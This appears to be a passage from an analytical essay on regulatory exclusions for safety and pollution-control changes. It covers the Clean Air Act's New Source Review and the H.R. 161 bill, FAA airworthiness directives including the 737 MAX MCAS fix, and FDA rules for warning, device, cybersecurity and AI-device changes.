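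### What remained of the exclusion

The ruling removed EPA's 1992 and 2002 exclusions from New Source Review. Owners now needed a permit before installing a control device that would significantly increase another pollutant, unless reductions elsewhere at the plant cancelled the increase or a cap covered it. For example, the chemical plant described in Seitz's guidance could no longer avoid review of its oxidiser by showing a net benefit.

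The court did not strike down the 1975 exclusion from the performance standards, at 40 CFR 60.14(e)(5). Oddly, the same device could therefore be exempt from one programme and subject to the other, although both use the same statutory definition of modification. The court's reading of "change" would seem to threaten the 1975 exclusion too, if someone brought a suitable challenge.

States could also still simplify permitting for projects with small side effects. Texas had offered a "standard permit" for some pollution control projects since 1993 and extended it to all pollutants in 1994. To use it, an owner registers a project and accepts a preset list of conditions instead of negotiating an individual permit. After the 2005 ruling, Texas restricted the standard permit to "minor" review, which covers changes below the federal thresholds for New Source Review. If a project's collateral emissions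 reach those thresholds, the owner needs an individual permit.

Under the Texas rule, the owner of a new control device registers it 30 days before construction and can start after the 30 days, or sooner with written acceptance. An owner who replaces an existing device without increasing any emissions can register up to 30 days after starting. The head of the state agency can withhold the permit until the owner deals with any concerns about health or a possible breach of national air-quality standards. So owners get a quick and fairly predictable answer, and officials learn about every project, which was not the case under the 1992 exclusion for utilities.

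EPA rejected the Texas permit in September 2010, more than three years after its deadline. It objected that the permit was not limited to one type of plant, and that the rule did not specify how the agency head should use his discretion, so two officials might reach different results. Texas, the power company Luminant and several business groups sued. In *Luminant Generation Company, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found that neither requirement applied to minor review. For small changes, the Act requires only enough regulation to ensure that the air meets national standards, and Texas barred the permit for any project that might violate them.

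Elrod also pointed out that seven months earlier EPA had approved a more lenient Georgia rule that exempts control projects from minor construction permits altogether. She sent the Texas permit back for prompt reconsideration. That October, EPA conceded to the Fifth Circuit that its rejection of a related Texas rule could not be upheld either. *Luminant* did not reopen the 2005 question, because Texas had already given up on excusing projects with large side effects.

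### What H.R. 161 would change

A bill now before Congress would restore the exclusion by statute, after EPA failed to do so by regulation. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 161, in January 2025, and a committee reported an amended version in April 2026. The amended text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2026), would rewrite the definition of "modification."

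A change would count as increasing emissions only if it raised the plant's maximum achievable hourly emission rate above the highest rate achievable in any hour of the previous ten years. Even then, it would not be a modification if it was "designed" to reduce any pollutant per unit of production, or to restore, maintain or improve the plant's reliability or safety. This exclusion would apply unless EPA's Administrator determined that the increase in the hourly rate would harm health or the environment. To be a modification under New Source Review, a change would also have to significantly increase actual annual emissions.

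Measuring pollution per unit of production can hide an increase in the total. Suppose a power plant emits 1.0 kilogram of a pollutant per megawatt-hour and produces 1.0 million megawatt-hours a year. After a renovation, it emits 0.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour and produces 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, so its annual emissions rise from 1.0 million kilograms to 1.17 million.

before: 1.0 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 kg, or 1,000 metric tons

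after: 0.9 × 1,300,000 = 1,170,000 kg, or 1,170 metric tons

The rate has fallen by 10%, but the total has risen by 17%. At the lower rate, any growth in output above about 11% would raise the total. Whether the bill's tests would catch the increase depends on how the plant produces the extra electricity.

| | Before | After: longer hours | After: larger capacity | After: larger capacity, shorter hours |
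|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (megawatts) | 200 | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Hours at full capacity per year | 5,000 | 6,500 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Output (million megawatt-hours) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| Maximum hourly emissions (kg) | 200 | 180 | 234 | 234 |
| Annual emissions (metric tons) | 1,000 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 936 |

If the plant runs longer at the same capacity, its maximum hourly emissions fall from 200 to 180 kilograms. The renovation is therefore not a modification under the bill, which does not count the extra 170 metric tons emitted each year. The Administrator cannot intervene, because the exception for harm applies only when the hourly rate has risen.

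Under current law, officials would ask why the plant was running longer. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that lets an owner leave out extra emissions if the old unit could have met the higher demand and the increase is unrelated to the project. If the renovated plant runs longer because the project made it cheaper or more reliable, the owner must count the increase. The reason can be difficult to establish, and the bill would remove the need to do so by ignoring the extra hours.

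If the renovation instead raises the plant's capacity to 260 megawatts, maximum hourly emissions rise to 234 kilograms, which counts as an increase under the hourly test. The owner can still rely on the exclusion because the renovation cuts pollution per megawatt-hour. New Source Review would apply only if the Administrator found that the additional 34 kilograms an hour would do harm. The owner might avoid even that inquiry by using the ten-year window. If the plant could have emitted 240 kilograms an hour eight years ago, before its boiler deteriorated, 234 kilograms is not an increase.

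The annual test matters when a larger plant runs for fewer hours. At 4,000 hours, annual emissions fall to 936 metric tons, so the owner would not need a New Source Review permit even if the Administrator found the higher hourly rate harmful. The performance standards could still apply, because the bill adds the annual test only to New Source Review.

### The word "designed" and the exception for harm

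EPA dropped its proposed primary-purpose test in 2002 because it did not want to investigate owners' motives. The word "designed" in H.R. 161 could bring those investigations back, since an official might decide what a change is designed to do from the engineering plans or from the owner's reasons for paying for it. The bill also does not require pollution control, reliability or safety to be the main aim, so an owner who combines a large expansion with better safety valves could at least argue that the whole project qualifies. The manufacturer in Seitz's guidance, whose rebuilt production line did not qualify because the environmental gain was incidental, would have a respectable case under the bill.

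The exclusion would also cover genuine repairs. The owner in the first section's example, who left a known fault alone for fear of review, could fix it with much less worry. But the bill has none of the conditions that EPA attached to the 2002 exclusion. Owners would not have to show a net benefit, keep collateral emissions low, offset increases in polluted areas or notify anyone. A change would qualify if it reduced "any" pollutant per unit of production, even if it increased another.

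Much would therefore depend on the Administrator, who would first have to learn of the project. The bill sets no deadline for a determination and does not specify what happens if the owner has already built the project by then. It also doesn't require the Administrator to weigh the harm against the project's benefits. Administrators could interpret "an adverse effect" to cover almost any increase or almost none, so owners could be less certain of their position than the bill's supporters hope.

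### The arguments and the bill's prospects

Supporters mostly argue that the bill would make the rules more predictable. Griffith, in *What They Are Saying*, says it clarifies how EPA interprets New Source Review. The law firm Baker Botts, in *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* (2026), expects it to help most with projects that could count as either routine maintenance, which is already exempt, or modification. Owners could plan to modernise with less legal risk. According to the American Public Power Association, the majority's witnesses at a hearing on the bill also cited economic competitiveness, energy security and the AI race.

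The minority's witnesses warned that broad exemptions would weaken emission controls and cause more harm to health. Pallone (2025), the senior Democrat on the committee, said the bill would let polluters "cook the books" on cancer-causing emissions and allow more pollution in places that already have bad air. He repeated the accusation about emissions measurement at the full committee's January meeting (Pallone, 2026).

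"Cook the books" is unfair to the hourly test itself, which EPA has long used for the performance standards. But opponents are right about its effect in New Source Review, where a plant could raise its annual emissions by 17% without any increase under the hourly test. The supporters' case is strongest for repairs that would not raise annual emissions much but whose owners fear a dispute with EPA over the forecast. It is weaker for other projects, because New Source Review already ignores changes that do not significantly increase annual emissions. Apart from those disputed forecasts, the bill would newly exempt only projects that do. Some of those projects may still be worthwhile, for example if the renovated plant displaces a dirtier one, but the bill does not require anyone to check whether they are.

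The bill narrowly passed the subcommittee, 12 to 11, in December 2025 and the full committee, 28 to 23, in January 2026. wtfvote.us' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, a legislation-tracking page, lists the bill's placement on the House calendar on April 28 as its latest action. Earlier that month, the House passed another Clean Air Act bill, on foreign emissions, by 220 to 208, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Excluding Foreign Emissions in Air Evaluations Passes House* (2026).

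Congress has since passed a much larger permitting bill without restoring the exclusion. The table of contents of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) lists changes to the rules on environmental assessments, clean water and endangered species, but no section on New Source Review. The House approved the bill by 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent it to President Trump, who has signalled he will sign it, according to NPR's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026).

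EPA is pursuing one related change on its own. Its proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, would let owners build non-emitting parts of a plant before they have a permit, much as H.R. 161 would. The proposal does not address the exclusion for control projects, which EPA cannot restore without Congress. H.R. 161 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and the Republicans who sponsored it are about to lose their majority.

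## Safety changes ordered by a regulator

Under the Clean Air Act exclusions, owners chose their own projects and then claimed an exclusion for them. Aviation authorities, by contrast, often identify a fault themselves and issue an airworthiness directive (AD), a binding order to correct it in every affected aircraft. An owner can't pass off an upgrade as a safety change under an AD, because the authority has already decided what the change is for.

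US law spares these ordered changes from newer design standards only in its rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. Under the airworthiness standards, which concern whether an aircraft is safe to fly, an ordered change faces the same test as any other. Even so, most repairs should leave the exemption intact, and a change that does end it usually ends it for only part of the aircraft.

### How an old design stays exempt

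The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each design of aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must meet the standards in force when it applies, and can keep building the same design after the standards for new designs become stricter. The FAA sometimes extends a new standard to existing aircraft if it finds that the benefit across the fleet justifies the cost.

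Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to offer an aircraft with a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet current standards. This was little burden while the standards hardly changed, but when they began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor decided to require a new certificate only for very extensive changes. Manufacturers increasingly kept old designs in production and altered them a little at a time. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2000) that by the end of the century, some aircraft still in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. These aircraft also raised international concern that they had an unfair advantage over new designs.

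The FAA responded with a rule in 2000 that shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers. Previously, a manufacturer could keep to the old standards unless the FAA showed that they were inadequate for the change. Under the rule, the manufacturer must meet current standards for the change and the areas it affects, unless it can show that an exception applies.

### From a fault to an order

Much of the process depends on the manufacturer. According to the FAA's page *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the holder of the type certificate must notify the FAA when it learns of a failure, malfunction or defect in its product. It must also develop design changes to correct an unsafe condition and build the correction into future aircraft.

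Before the FAA issues a directive, it must find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. These requirements are in *Airworthiness Directives*, part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. A crack that forms because the designers made a bracket too thin would meet the second requirement, but a crack caused by one mechanic's mistake probably would not.

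If the FAA finds that the design itself must change, it can require the manufacturer to submit a fix for approval. Once the FAA approves the fix, section 21.99 in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* requires the manufacturer to make the technical details available to all operators of the design.

The FAA normally proposes a directive, invites comments and then issues a final rule. If owners have to act in less than 60 days, it can adopt the rule first and take comments afterwards, according to the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. It may then amend the rule if someone raises a substantial objection. It issues an emergency directive for faults that need immediate action.

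The EU's rules, in *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* (2013), require every directive to identify the unsafe condition, the aircraft affected, the action required, the deadline and the date the order takes effect. Naming the fault in advance makes the purpose of a change much easier to judge than it was under the Clean Air Act, because anyone can check whether the repair addresses the fault without guessing at the owner's motives.

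A US directive may require owners to inspect or replace a part, or to fly within certain limits. An owner who has not complied breaks the law on every flight. Such an owner may be able to fly to a repair base, but the FAA can refuse if it thinks the aircraft can't make the trip safely.

The directive also applies to aircraft that owners have already altered. Suppose the FAA orders airlines to replace a bracket, and one airline has already fitted a different bracket that leaves no room for the new part. The airline must ask the FAA to approve an "alternative method of compliance". It must show that its bracket removed the unsafe condition, or propose other steps to remove it.

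Anyone else may also propose an alternative, including a later deadline, if it provides an acceptable level of safety. The proposal usually goes to the operator's FAA inspector and then to the manager of the office named in the directive. Owners therefore have some freedom over how they correct the fault, but nobody may use an alternative until the manager approves it.

### Whether an ordered change brings in newer standards

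Section 21.101 of the federal rules determines which airworthiness standards a changed design must meet, and it contains no exception for changes that the FAA has ordered. FAA directives sometimes incorporate a service bulletin, in which the manufacturer describes work to be done on aircraft in service. In *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), the FAA tells its staff to use section 21.101 to assess every bulletin that contains a major design change. So an ordered change can, in principle, make the design subject to newer standards.

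For this to happen, the change normally has to be "significant". A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA looks at the effect on the whole aircraft. *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (FAA, 2016) gives examples that include pressurising a fuselage and converting a land-based aircraft to operate from water. Few repairs change an aircraft nearly this much. A European manufacturers' association told the FAA before the 2000 rule that few changes of any kind in a product's life are really significant. What counts as significant is still not perfectly clear, and in July an advisory committee on the rule, CPR ARC (2026), recommended that the FAA's guidance define a "product level change".

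An accident may disprove an assumption, for example that pilots would recognise a certain failure within seconds. If the criterion about assumptions then made the repair significant, the most serious faults could be the most expensive to correct. The FAA's guidance seems to avoid this problem because it refers to changes that themselves invalidate an assumption, whereas a repair would more often make the old assumption true again.

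Minor changes never count as significant, but a change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, structural strength, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Many safety repairs are meant to have such an effect, so they will often count as major and need an assessment of whether they are significant, even if the answer is obvious.

When a change is significant, current standards apply to the change and the areas it affects, while the old standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft. The FAA decided against applying current standards more widely, partly because redesigning parts that work well can introduce new faults. This limit also weakens the incentive to leave a fault alone. In the first section's example, the 20% chance of a full review meant the repair wasn't worth making. If the newer standards had applied only to the repaired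 part and cost $2 million to meet, the expected cost would have been $400,000. The owner would have gained $2.6 million by making the repair, even without a safety exclusion.

The manufacturer can keep an older standard even in an affected area if the newer one would not materially improve safety or would be impractical. "Impractical" means the cost is out of proportion to the safety gain, which is close to Shavell's argument for exempting old systems. Besides dollar amounts, the FAA considers how often the hazard occurs, how severe it could be, how well the design would deal with it under the new standard and what resources compliance would take.

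The FAA can also give credit for partial improvements. For example, a manufacturer might add winglets to an airliner and use new fasteners with sealed caps in the wing fuel tanks. These fasteners exceed the old standard for the tanks but don't meet the latest one on lightning. The FAA can accept them if the manufacturer shows that full compliance would add little to safety.

Some changes must meet a newer standard even though they are not significant, because the old standards did not anticipate the technology. For example, the standards for an old airliner may not require electronics to be protected against lightning and strong radio fields, but the FAA will require that protection for a new electronic display of flight-critical air data. A safety fix that relies on modern electronics could face the same requirement. This seems reasonable, since the cost is limited to the new equipment and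 the fix could introduce a new hazard without the protection.

The rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency work differently, because only a "voluntary" design change can trigger them. Suppose a manufacturer corrects a handling fault by adding a small fin, which makes the aircraft slightly noisier and less efficient. If the manufacturer adds the fin on its own initiative, it must deal with the noise and efficiency rules for changed aircraft, but if the FAA orders the fin, the change is not voluntary and does not trigger those rules. This is a full safety exclusion, and it depends entirely on the official order. It sets no limit on the extra noise, so people living near an airport have to rely on the FAA to notice the side effect when it approves the fix.

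Under the guidance in *21.A.90A Scope* from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, a change that a directive makes mandatory should normally count as major, which means a more demanding approval. The manufacturer and EASA can agree to treat a simple change as minor, because EASA is already involved in correcting the fault. If EASA approved a change as minor before deciding to mandate it, the change usually keeps that status, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the approval.

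### Improvements that nobody ordered

Section 21.99 also lets a manufacturer submit a change that would make an aircraft safer when there is no unsafe condition to correct. If the FAA approves the change, the manufacturer must tell all operators about it, but they don't have to install it.

| | Change ordered by a directive | Voluntary safety improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is needed | FAA | Manufacturer, operator or another company |
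| Whether owners must make it | Yes, unless the FAA approves an alternative | No |
| Newer airworthiness standards | Can apply, mainly if the change is significant | Same test |
| Noise, emissions and fuel-efficiency rules | Not triggered | Triggered if the change may make the aircraft worse in these respects |

Before the FAA adopted the 2000 rule, several organisations warned that it would discourage voluntary improvements. They were especially worried about small, old aircraft, which owners often improve with equipment from companies other than the original manufacturer. These companies need a supplemental type certificate, and the rule would apply to them too. The Experimental Aircraft Association predicted that the rule "will block safety improvements in general aviation aircraft", because few people would attempt them if approval became this difficult. More than half of the roughly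 90 comments on the proposed rule concerned small aircraft or supplemental certificates.

The FAA disagreed that the rule would be a disincentive, but it made an exception for aircraft weighing up to 6,000 pounds and for helicopters without turbine engines weighing up to 3,000 pounds. For these, the old standards remain the starting point, and the FAA has to identify any newer standard it wants to apply. This was probably the right concession, because the companies that modify small aircraft have few customers to share the cost of an approval, and the aircraft are simple enough for officials to work out which newer standards matter.

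The exception covers all changes to a small aircraft, including those that do nothing for safety. US rules contain at least one narrower exclusion, which depends on the change's purpose. Changes to a helicopter's airframe that help it fly safely with external equipment don't count as noise changes, even if nobody ordered them. This class is so small that an owner would find it hard to claim the exclusion for much else.

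The FAA's method of grouping changes to larger aircraft offers some protection against bundling, because it treats changes as related only if one depends on another. If a manufacturer lengthens a fuselage to carry more passengers, the extra weight and more powerful engines belong to the same group because they result from the added length. New cockpit instruments installed at the same time are a separate change. A manufacturer that combined an ordered repair with an unrelated increase in thrust would therefore have to justify the thrust increase separately.

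The FAA also adds up successive changes. In its example, a manufacturer proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%, after earlier increases of 4% and 3% that did not bring in newer standards. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%, counting from the last time the standards for the affected area were updated. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority wanted to count from the original design, arguing that a changed product should not be able to use outdated standards indefinitely.

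The British approach would catch more gradual change. But the FAA's baseline makes sense if the aim is to keep the standards reasonably current, because an area that has just met the latest standards no longer has an old exemption. The FAA's staff must also consider cumulative effects when they assess service bulletins, so a long series of safety repairs could in theory add up to a significant change.

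### The order that returned the 737 MAX to service

The Boeing 737 MAX was a revised version of an airliner first designed in the 1960s. US standards require an aircraft's control column to become harder to pull as the angle of attack rises. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and an aircraft can stall if the angle becomes too steep. To meet the requirement at steep angles, Boeing gave the MAX a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. If a single sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

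Two of the aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Approved* (2020). After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive that revised the flight manual and told pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. It did not require a software change. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the fleet.

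The FAA proposed a new directive in August 2020 and issued it on November 18. Airlines had to make the required corrections before further flight (FAA, Federal Register, 2020). The directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2020), contains the main design changes.

| Fault or risk | Ordered change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS needs input from both sensors, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
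| MCAS could activate again and again | It can activate only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle |
| MCAS could move the stabiliser too far | A limit ensures that the pilot can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone |
| A flight computer could send a wrong command to the stabiliser | The computers monitor themselves and each other |
| Pilots might not know that the sensors disagreed | A message appears on the cockpit display |
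| Some of the stabiliser's wiring was too close together | Airlines must separate the wires |

Airlines also had to revise the flight manual, test the sensors and make a trial flight with each aircraft before carrying passengers. These tests could reveal a badly fitted part in a particular aircraft, which approval of the design could not. The directive applied only to aircraft that had received their airworthiness certificates by the time of the grounding. Boeing had to make the changes to any others before they could receive certificates.

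As a collateral effect of the new software, the pilot loses the protection that MCAS provides at steep angles when the sensors disagree. The FAA accepted this because the MAX should never reach such angles in normal flight, and because its tests showed that pilots could still fly and land the aircraft safely without MCAS. It compared the loss of MCAS to an engine failure, since a twin-engine airliner must be able to land safely on one engine. Given the earlier crashes, it was clearly better for MCAS to switch off too readily than to act on a false reading.

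Some commenters, including relatives of people who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, questioned the basic design and whether the aircraft should have MCAS at all. The FAA answered that its regulations allow manufacturers to use such systems to meet the handling requirements. That is a good answer on whether the MAX complied with the standards, but it doesn't settle whether an old design that needs such software should stay in production. A directive is poorly suited to that question, because it exists to correct a particular unsafe condition.

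The ordered changes replaced software, moved wires and rewrote procedures, but did not alter the aircraft's configuration or construction, so they would be hard to call significant under the FAA's criteria. The FAA still tested the new software against its safety standards for airliners, including the requirement that an aircraft can keep flying and land safely after any single failure. A regulator can therefore review an ordered change rigorously while leaving most of the design under its old standards.

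### Delay and dependence on the manufacturer

An order takes the choice of qualifying changes away from the owner and also reduces the reward for waiting. An airline that repairs a fault voluntarily may spend money that its competitors save, but a directive requires all of them to act. The MAX directive gave airlines credit for certain work they had already done, so those that started early did not have to pay for it twice.

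Because of the noise exclusion, a manufacturer whose safety fix would make an aircraft noisier has a reason to ask the FAA to order the fix. But the FAA must find a product unsafe before issuing a directive, and few manufacturers would want that finding, since it can damage sales and help people who sue them. Those risks probably prevent most abuse, but they may also discourage a manufacturer from reporting a fault it is unsure about.

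Ordering a safety change takes time. More than three months passed between the proposed MAX directive and the final one, after a redesign that had already taken more than a year. The delay was expensive for Boeing and the airlines, but it did not put passengers at risk because the aircraft were grounded. When a fleet is still in service, the FAA has to choose between waiting for a complete repair and ordering something quicker. The 2018 flight-manual directive was a quicker measure. It relied on pilots to cope with the fault and did not prevent the second crash.

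A regulator can also order only changes that it understands. The manufacturer knows the design best, so it supplies much of the evidence about a fault as well as the proposed repair. For the MAX, the FAA brought in people with less reason to defend the original design. One panel included FAA specialists who had not worked on the aircraft's certification, along with experts from the US Air Force, NASA and a government transport research centre. The FAA resolved every problem that the panel said must be fixed before the aircraft returned to service. Separately, the FAA and the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities had airline pilots of varying experience try the new procedures, and concluded that MAX pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator.

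Public comments changed much less. The FAA received about 230 submissions on the proposal, but the final directive differed only in minor respects, such as corrections to two checklists. By that stage the design was nearly finished, and few outsiders could have tested the software. Expert review was more useful because the panel examined the redesign while Boeing could still change it. A regulator can give a grounded airliner that much scrutiny, but it could hardly do the same for every routine directive. For those, it relies heavily on the manufacturer's reports, and a manufacturer that misunderstands its own product can lead the regulator to order the wrong repair.

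## Safety changes to drugs and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug or high-risk device together with its labelling, and most later changes also need approval. But the manufacturer can put certain safety changes into effect while the FDA is still reviewing them.

Most of these products are not exempt systems. A drug that FDA approved in 1995 keeps its approval when the maker proposes a new warning, and the only question is whether the maker must wait to add it. The maker therefore has less to lose than the plant owner in the first section's example, whose repair could end an exemption. Two groups of devices do have an exemption that a change can end: devices still sold in the EU under certificates older than its current device law, and internet-connected devices that FDA authorised before new US cybersecurity duties took effect in 2023.

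### Stronger warnings on drugs

Suppose 50,000 people start taking a drug each month, and a stronger warning would prevent one serious reaction for every 10,000 of them. Each month of waiting for approval then allows five serious reactions that the warning would have prevented, or 30 over a six-month review.

The federal rule *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR) sorts changes to approved drugs mainly by each change's potential to do harm.

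| Category | When the maker can distribute the changed product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | After FDA approves the change | A new formulation, or most labelling changes |
| Moderate | 30 days after FDA receives the application, unless FDA objects | A new container that does not affect the drug's quality |
| Moderate, on FDA's list for faster treatment | As soon as FDA receives the application | A stronger warning |
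| Minor | At once, with a report in the next annual report | An editorial correction to the label |

Under section 314.70(c)(6)(iii), a maker can add or strengthen a warning, a precaution, a listed side effect or a contraindication (a reason not to give the drug to certain patients). It can also strengthen statements about abuse, dependence or overdose, add dosing instructions that make the drug safer, and delete false or unsupported claims. It can't use this route to weaken a warning or advertise a new use. These limits make the exclusion hard to abuse, because an official can usually compare two versions of the label and tell whether a change strengthens or weakens its safety information.

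The maker files an application marked "Changes Being Effected", with a full explanation, the date of the change and 12 copies of the printed label. Changes to two parts of the labelling normally still need prior approval: the "Highlights", a summary of the information for doctors, and most of the Medication Guide, a leaflet that patients receive with some drugs. A new warning can therefore appear in the full text months before it reaches the Highlights, which are probably what a busy doctor reads. FDA can waive the approval requirement for the Highlights or ask the maker to change them immediately.

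FDA can reject an application for a label change after the new label is already in use. When it rejects a manufacturing change, the rule expressly lets it order the maker to stop distributing the drug. The rule has no similar provision for warnings, so FDA would have to rely on its general powers against false or misleading labelling. The difference is reasonable, since an unnecessary warning is usually less dangerous than a badly made drug and easier to withdraw.

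### The 2008 limit to new information

In August 2008 FDA restricted the route to changes that reflect "newly acquired information". FDA's *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) defines this as information that the maker had not previously submitted to the agency. It can come from new studies, reports of side effects or a new analysis of old data, but it must reveal a risk that is more severe, more frequent or of a different type than FDA had seen before.

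The baseline is what FDA has on file, so a maker that discovered a risk years ago and never reported it can still use the route. Refusing would keep the warning off the label for longer, although allowing it may look like a reward for concealment. FDA also made clear that a maker does not lose the route by sharing data with the agency while they discuss what the label should say. Otherwise the maker would have had a reason to withhold the data until its application was ready.

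The same rule required evidence that the drug causes the harm, but for a warning that evidence need only be "reasonable", which is well short of proof. Some commenters wanted a lower standard for warnings that a maker chooses to add than for those it must add, and predicted that makers would use the rule as an excuse for delay. FDA refused, saying that it was only writing down its existing practice and that too many warnings can deter people from taking a useful drug or distract them from more important risks.

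The collateral effect of overwarning can outweigh a warning's benefit. Suppose the stronger warning in the earlier example also leads 2% of new patients, or 1,000 a month, to refuse the drug. If the drug would have prevented a heart attack in one in 100 of them, the warning prevents five serious reactions a month but results in ten heart attacks. FDA was right that a warning needs evidence behind it, but the example is a weaker argument for the limit to new information, since a warning based on old data may be just as accurate.

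FDA also argued in the same document that patients could not sue a company under state law for failing to add a warning if the company could not have added it through this route. Narrowing the route would therefore have protected companies from some lawsuits. In March 2009, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court allowed a suit by a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA, so it remained responsible for the old one.

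An exclusion can give a manufacturer more responsibility as well as more freedom, because a company that is allowed to fix a fault immediately has little excuse for not doing so. But makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label, so they can't use the exclusion to change it on their own initiative, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that this protects them from many suits over inadequate warnings.

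### Device changes before approval

High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, or PMA. According to FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval*, the maker must normally get approval before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Read literally, this rule covers every change that makes a device safer. Section 814.39(d) of the federal rules makes an exception for changes that improve the safety of the device or of its use.

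The exception covers only the four kinds of change listed on an archived FDA page. Three concern labelling: strengthening warnings, improving instructions for safe use, and removing misleading or unsupported uses. The fourth covers quality controls and manufacturing, such as adding a test on the production line. A redesigned battery or a new alarm is not on the list, even if it would save lives. Since 2008 the change must also reflect newly acquired information, and a new warning needs reasonable evidence of a causal link.

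The maker must mark the application as a "Special PMA Supplement", explain the basis for the change and give the date it takes effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the maker can make the change once FDA has acknowledged receipt. The archived FDA page said that FDA acknowledges at this step that the application qualifies for the special route, which would mean officials briefly check the maker's classification of the change before it takes effect. If FDA later refuses approval and the maker keeps the change, it is selling a device that differs from the approved one, and FDA can take enforcement action.

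For a redesign, the maker has to use another kind of supplement, and some kinds are fairly quick. FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes a "real-time" review, in which the maker and the agency go through a minor design or software change in a meeting. William Maisel, a Harvard cardiologist and device safety expert, saw a "loophole" in a system that let too many modified products reach the market through supplements, as Medtech Insight's *PMA Supplement Guidance Finally Finalized, But Questions Remain* (2008) reported. His criticism concerned supplements in general, most of which require prior approval. It is weaker against the special route, which does not allow redesigns.

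### Cybersecurity patches and bug fixes

Most devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a lighter process called 510(k). The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally, and FDA clears it for sale. A later change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA interprets this to include improvements, so a maker that changes a device to make it significantly safer will probably need a new clearance.

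Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a maker generally does not need a new 510(k) for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, provided the change has no other effect on the software or the device. The maker must confirm this by analysis or testing and keep a record of its decision and reasons. It does not have to notify FDA, which may see the record only if it inspects the company.

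Suppose the maker of a bedside monitor encrypts the data it sends to the nurses' station. If tests show that alarms still arrive on time, the maker can release the update and keep the results on file. If encryption delays the alarms by eight seconds, the maker must assess the update as it would any other software change. The maker will probably need a new 510(k) if the update creates a new risk of serious harm, calls for a new or altered safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects how well the device performs clinically.

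The word "solely" also prevents makers from bundling other changes with a security fix. If the maker adds a new heart-rhythm measurement to the same release, it can no longer rely on the security exclusion for the whole release. But the maker applies the test itself, so if it overlooks a side effect or chooses not to look for one, the lapse may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

FDA has a similar exclusion for bug fixes that only return software to the specification of the last cleared version. It would cover a fix to a pump that delivers 12 millilitres when its specification calls for 10, but not a change to a pump that correctly delivers 10 when doctors have since learned that 10 is dangerous. Boeing's repair of MCAS would have failed this test because the original design relied on a single sensor. The exclusion is easy to apply because the written specification is a clear baseline,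 but it does not cover some of the most serious faults.

For other software changes, too, the maker must compare the device with the version FDA last cleared, not the previous release, so a series of small updates can eventually require a new 510(k).

The security exclusion also preserves an exemption for older connected devices. Since March 2023, a company seeking authorisation for a connected device has had to show FDA how it will find and patch vulnerabilities, and provide a list of the device's software components. FDA applies these requirements to a previously authorised device only when a change requires a new submission. A pure security patch does not require one, so the maker can release it without meeting these requirements. The patch protects patients now, but an old device that receives only such patches may never have to meet the 2023 requirements.

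### Plans for changes agreed in advance

Makers of AI-enabled devices may want to retrain their software several times a year. In December 2022 Congress allowed FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so that the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Drug makers could already ask FDA to approve a similar protocol for manufacturing changes. The protocol sets out the tests a type of change must pass, and its approval can move that change into a lighter category of review.

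In its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, first finalized in December 2024, FDA asks the maker to describe each planned modification, how the maker will develop and test it, and its likely benefits and risks. Suppose a program flags suspected bleeding on brain scans and detects 92% of cases, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from newer scanners. The plan would specify where the new images will come from, how the maker will keep test images separate from training images, and how it will retrain the program. It would also set pass marks for the new version, such as detecting at least 92% of cases, with no more false alarms than before and no decline for any major group of patients. The plan would also explain how the maker will release the update, inform users and monitor the results.

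The maker can't release a version under the plan if it misses any of the pass marks. If retraining raises detection to 97% but also causes slightly more false alarms than the plan allows, the maker has to improve the version further or make a new submission, even if most doctors would welcome the trade-off. The maker accepts this fixed test in exchange for FDA not weighing each update individually.

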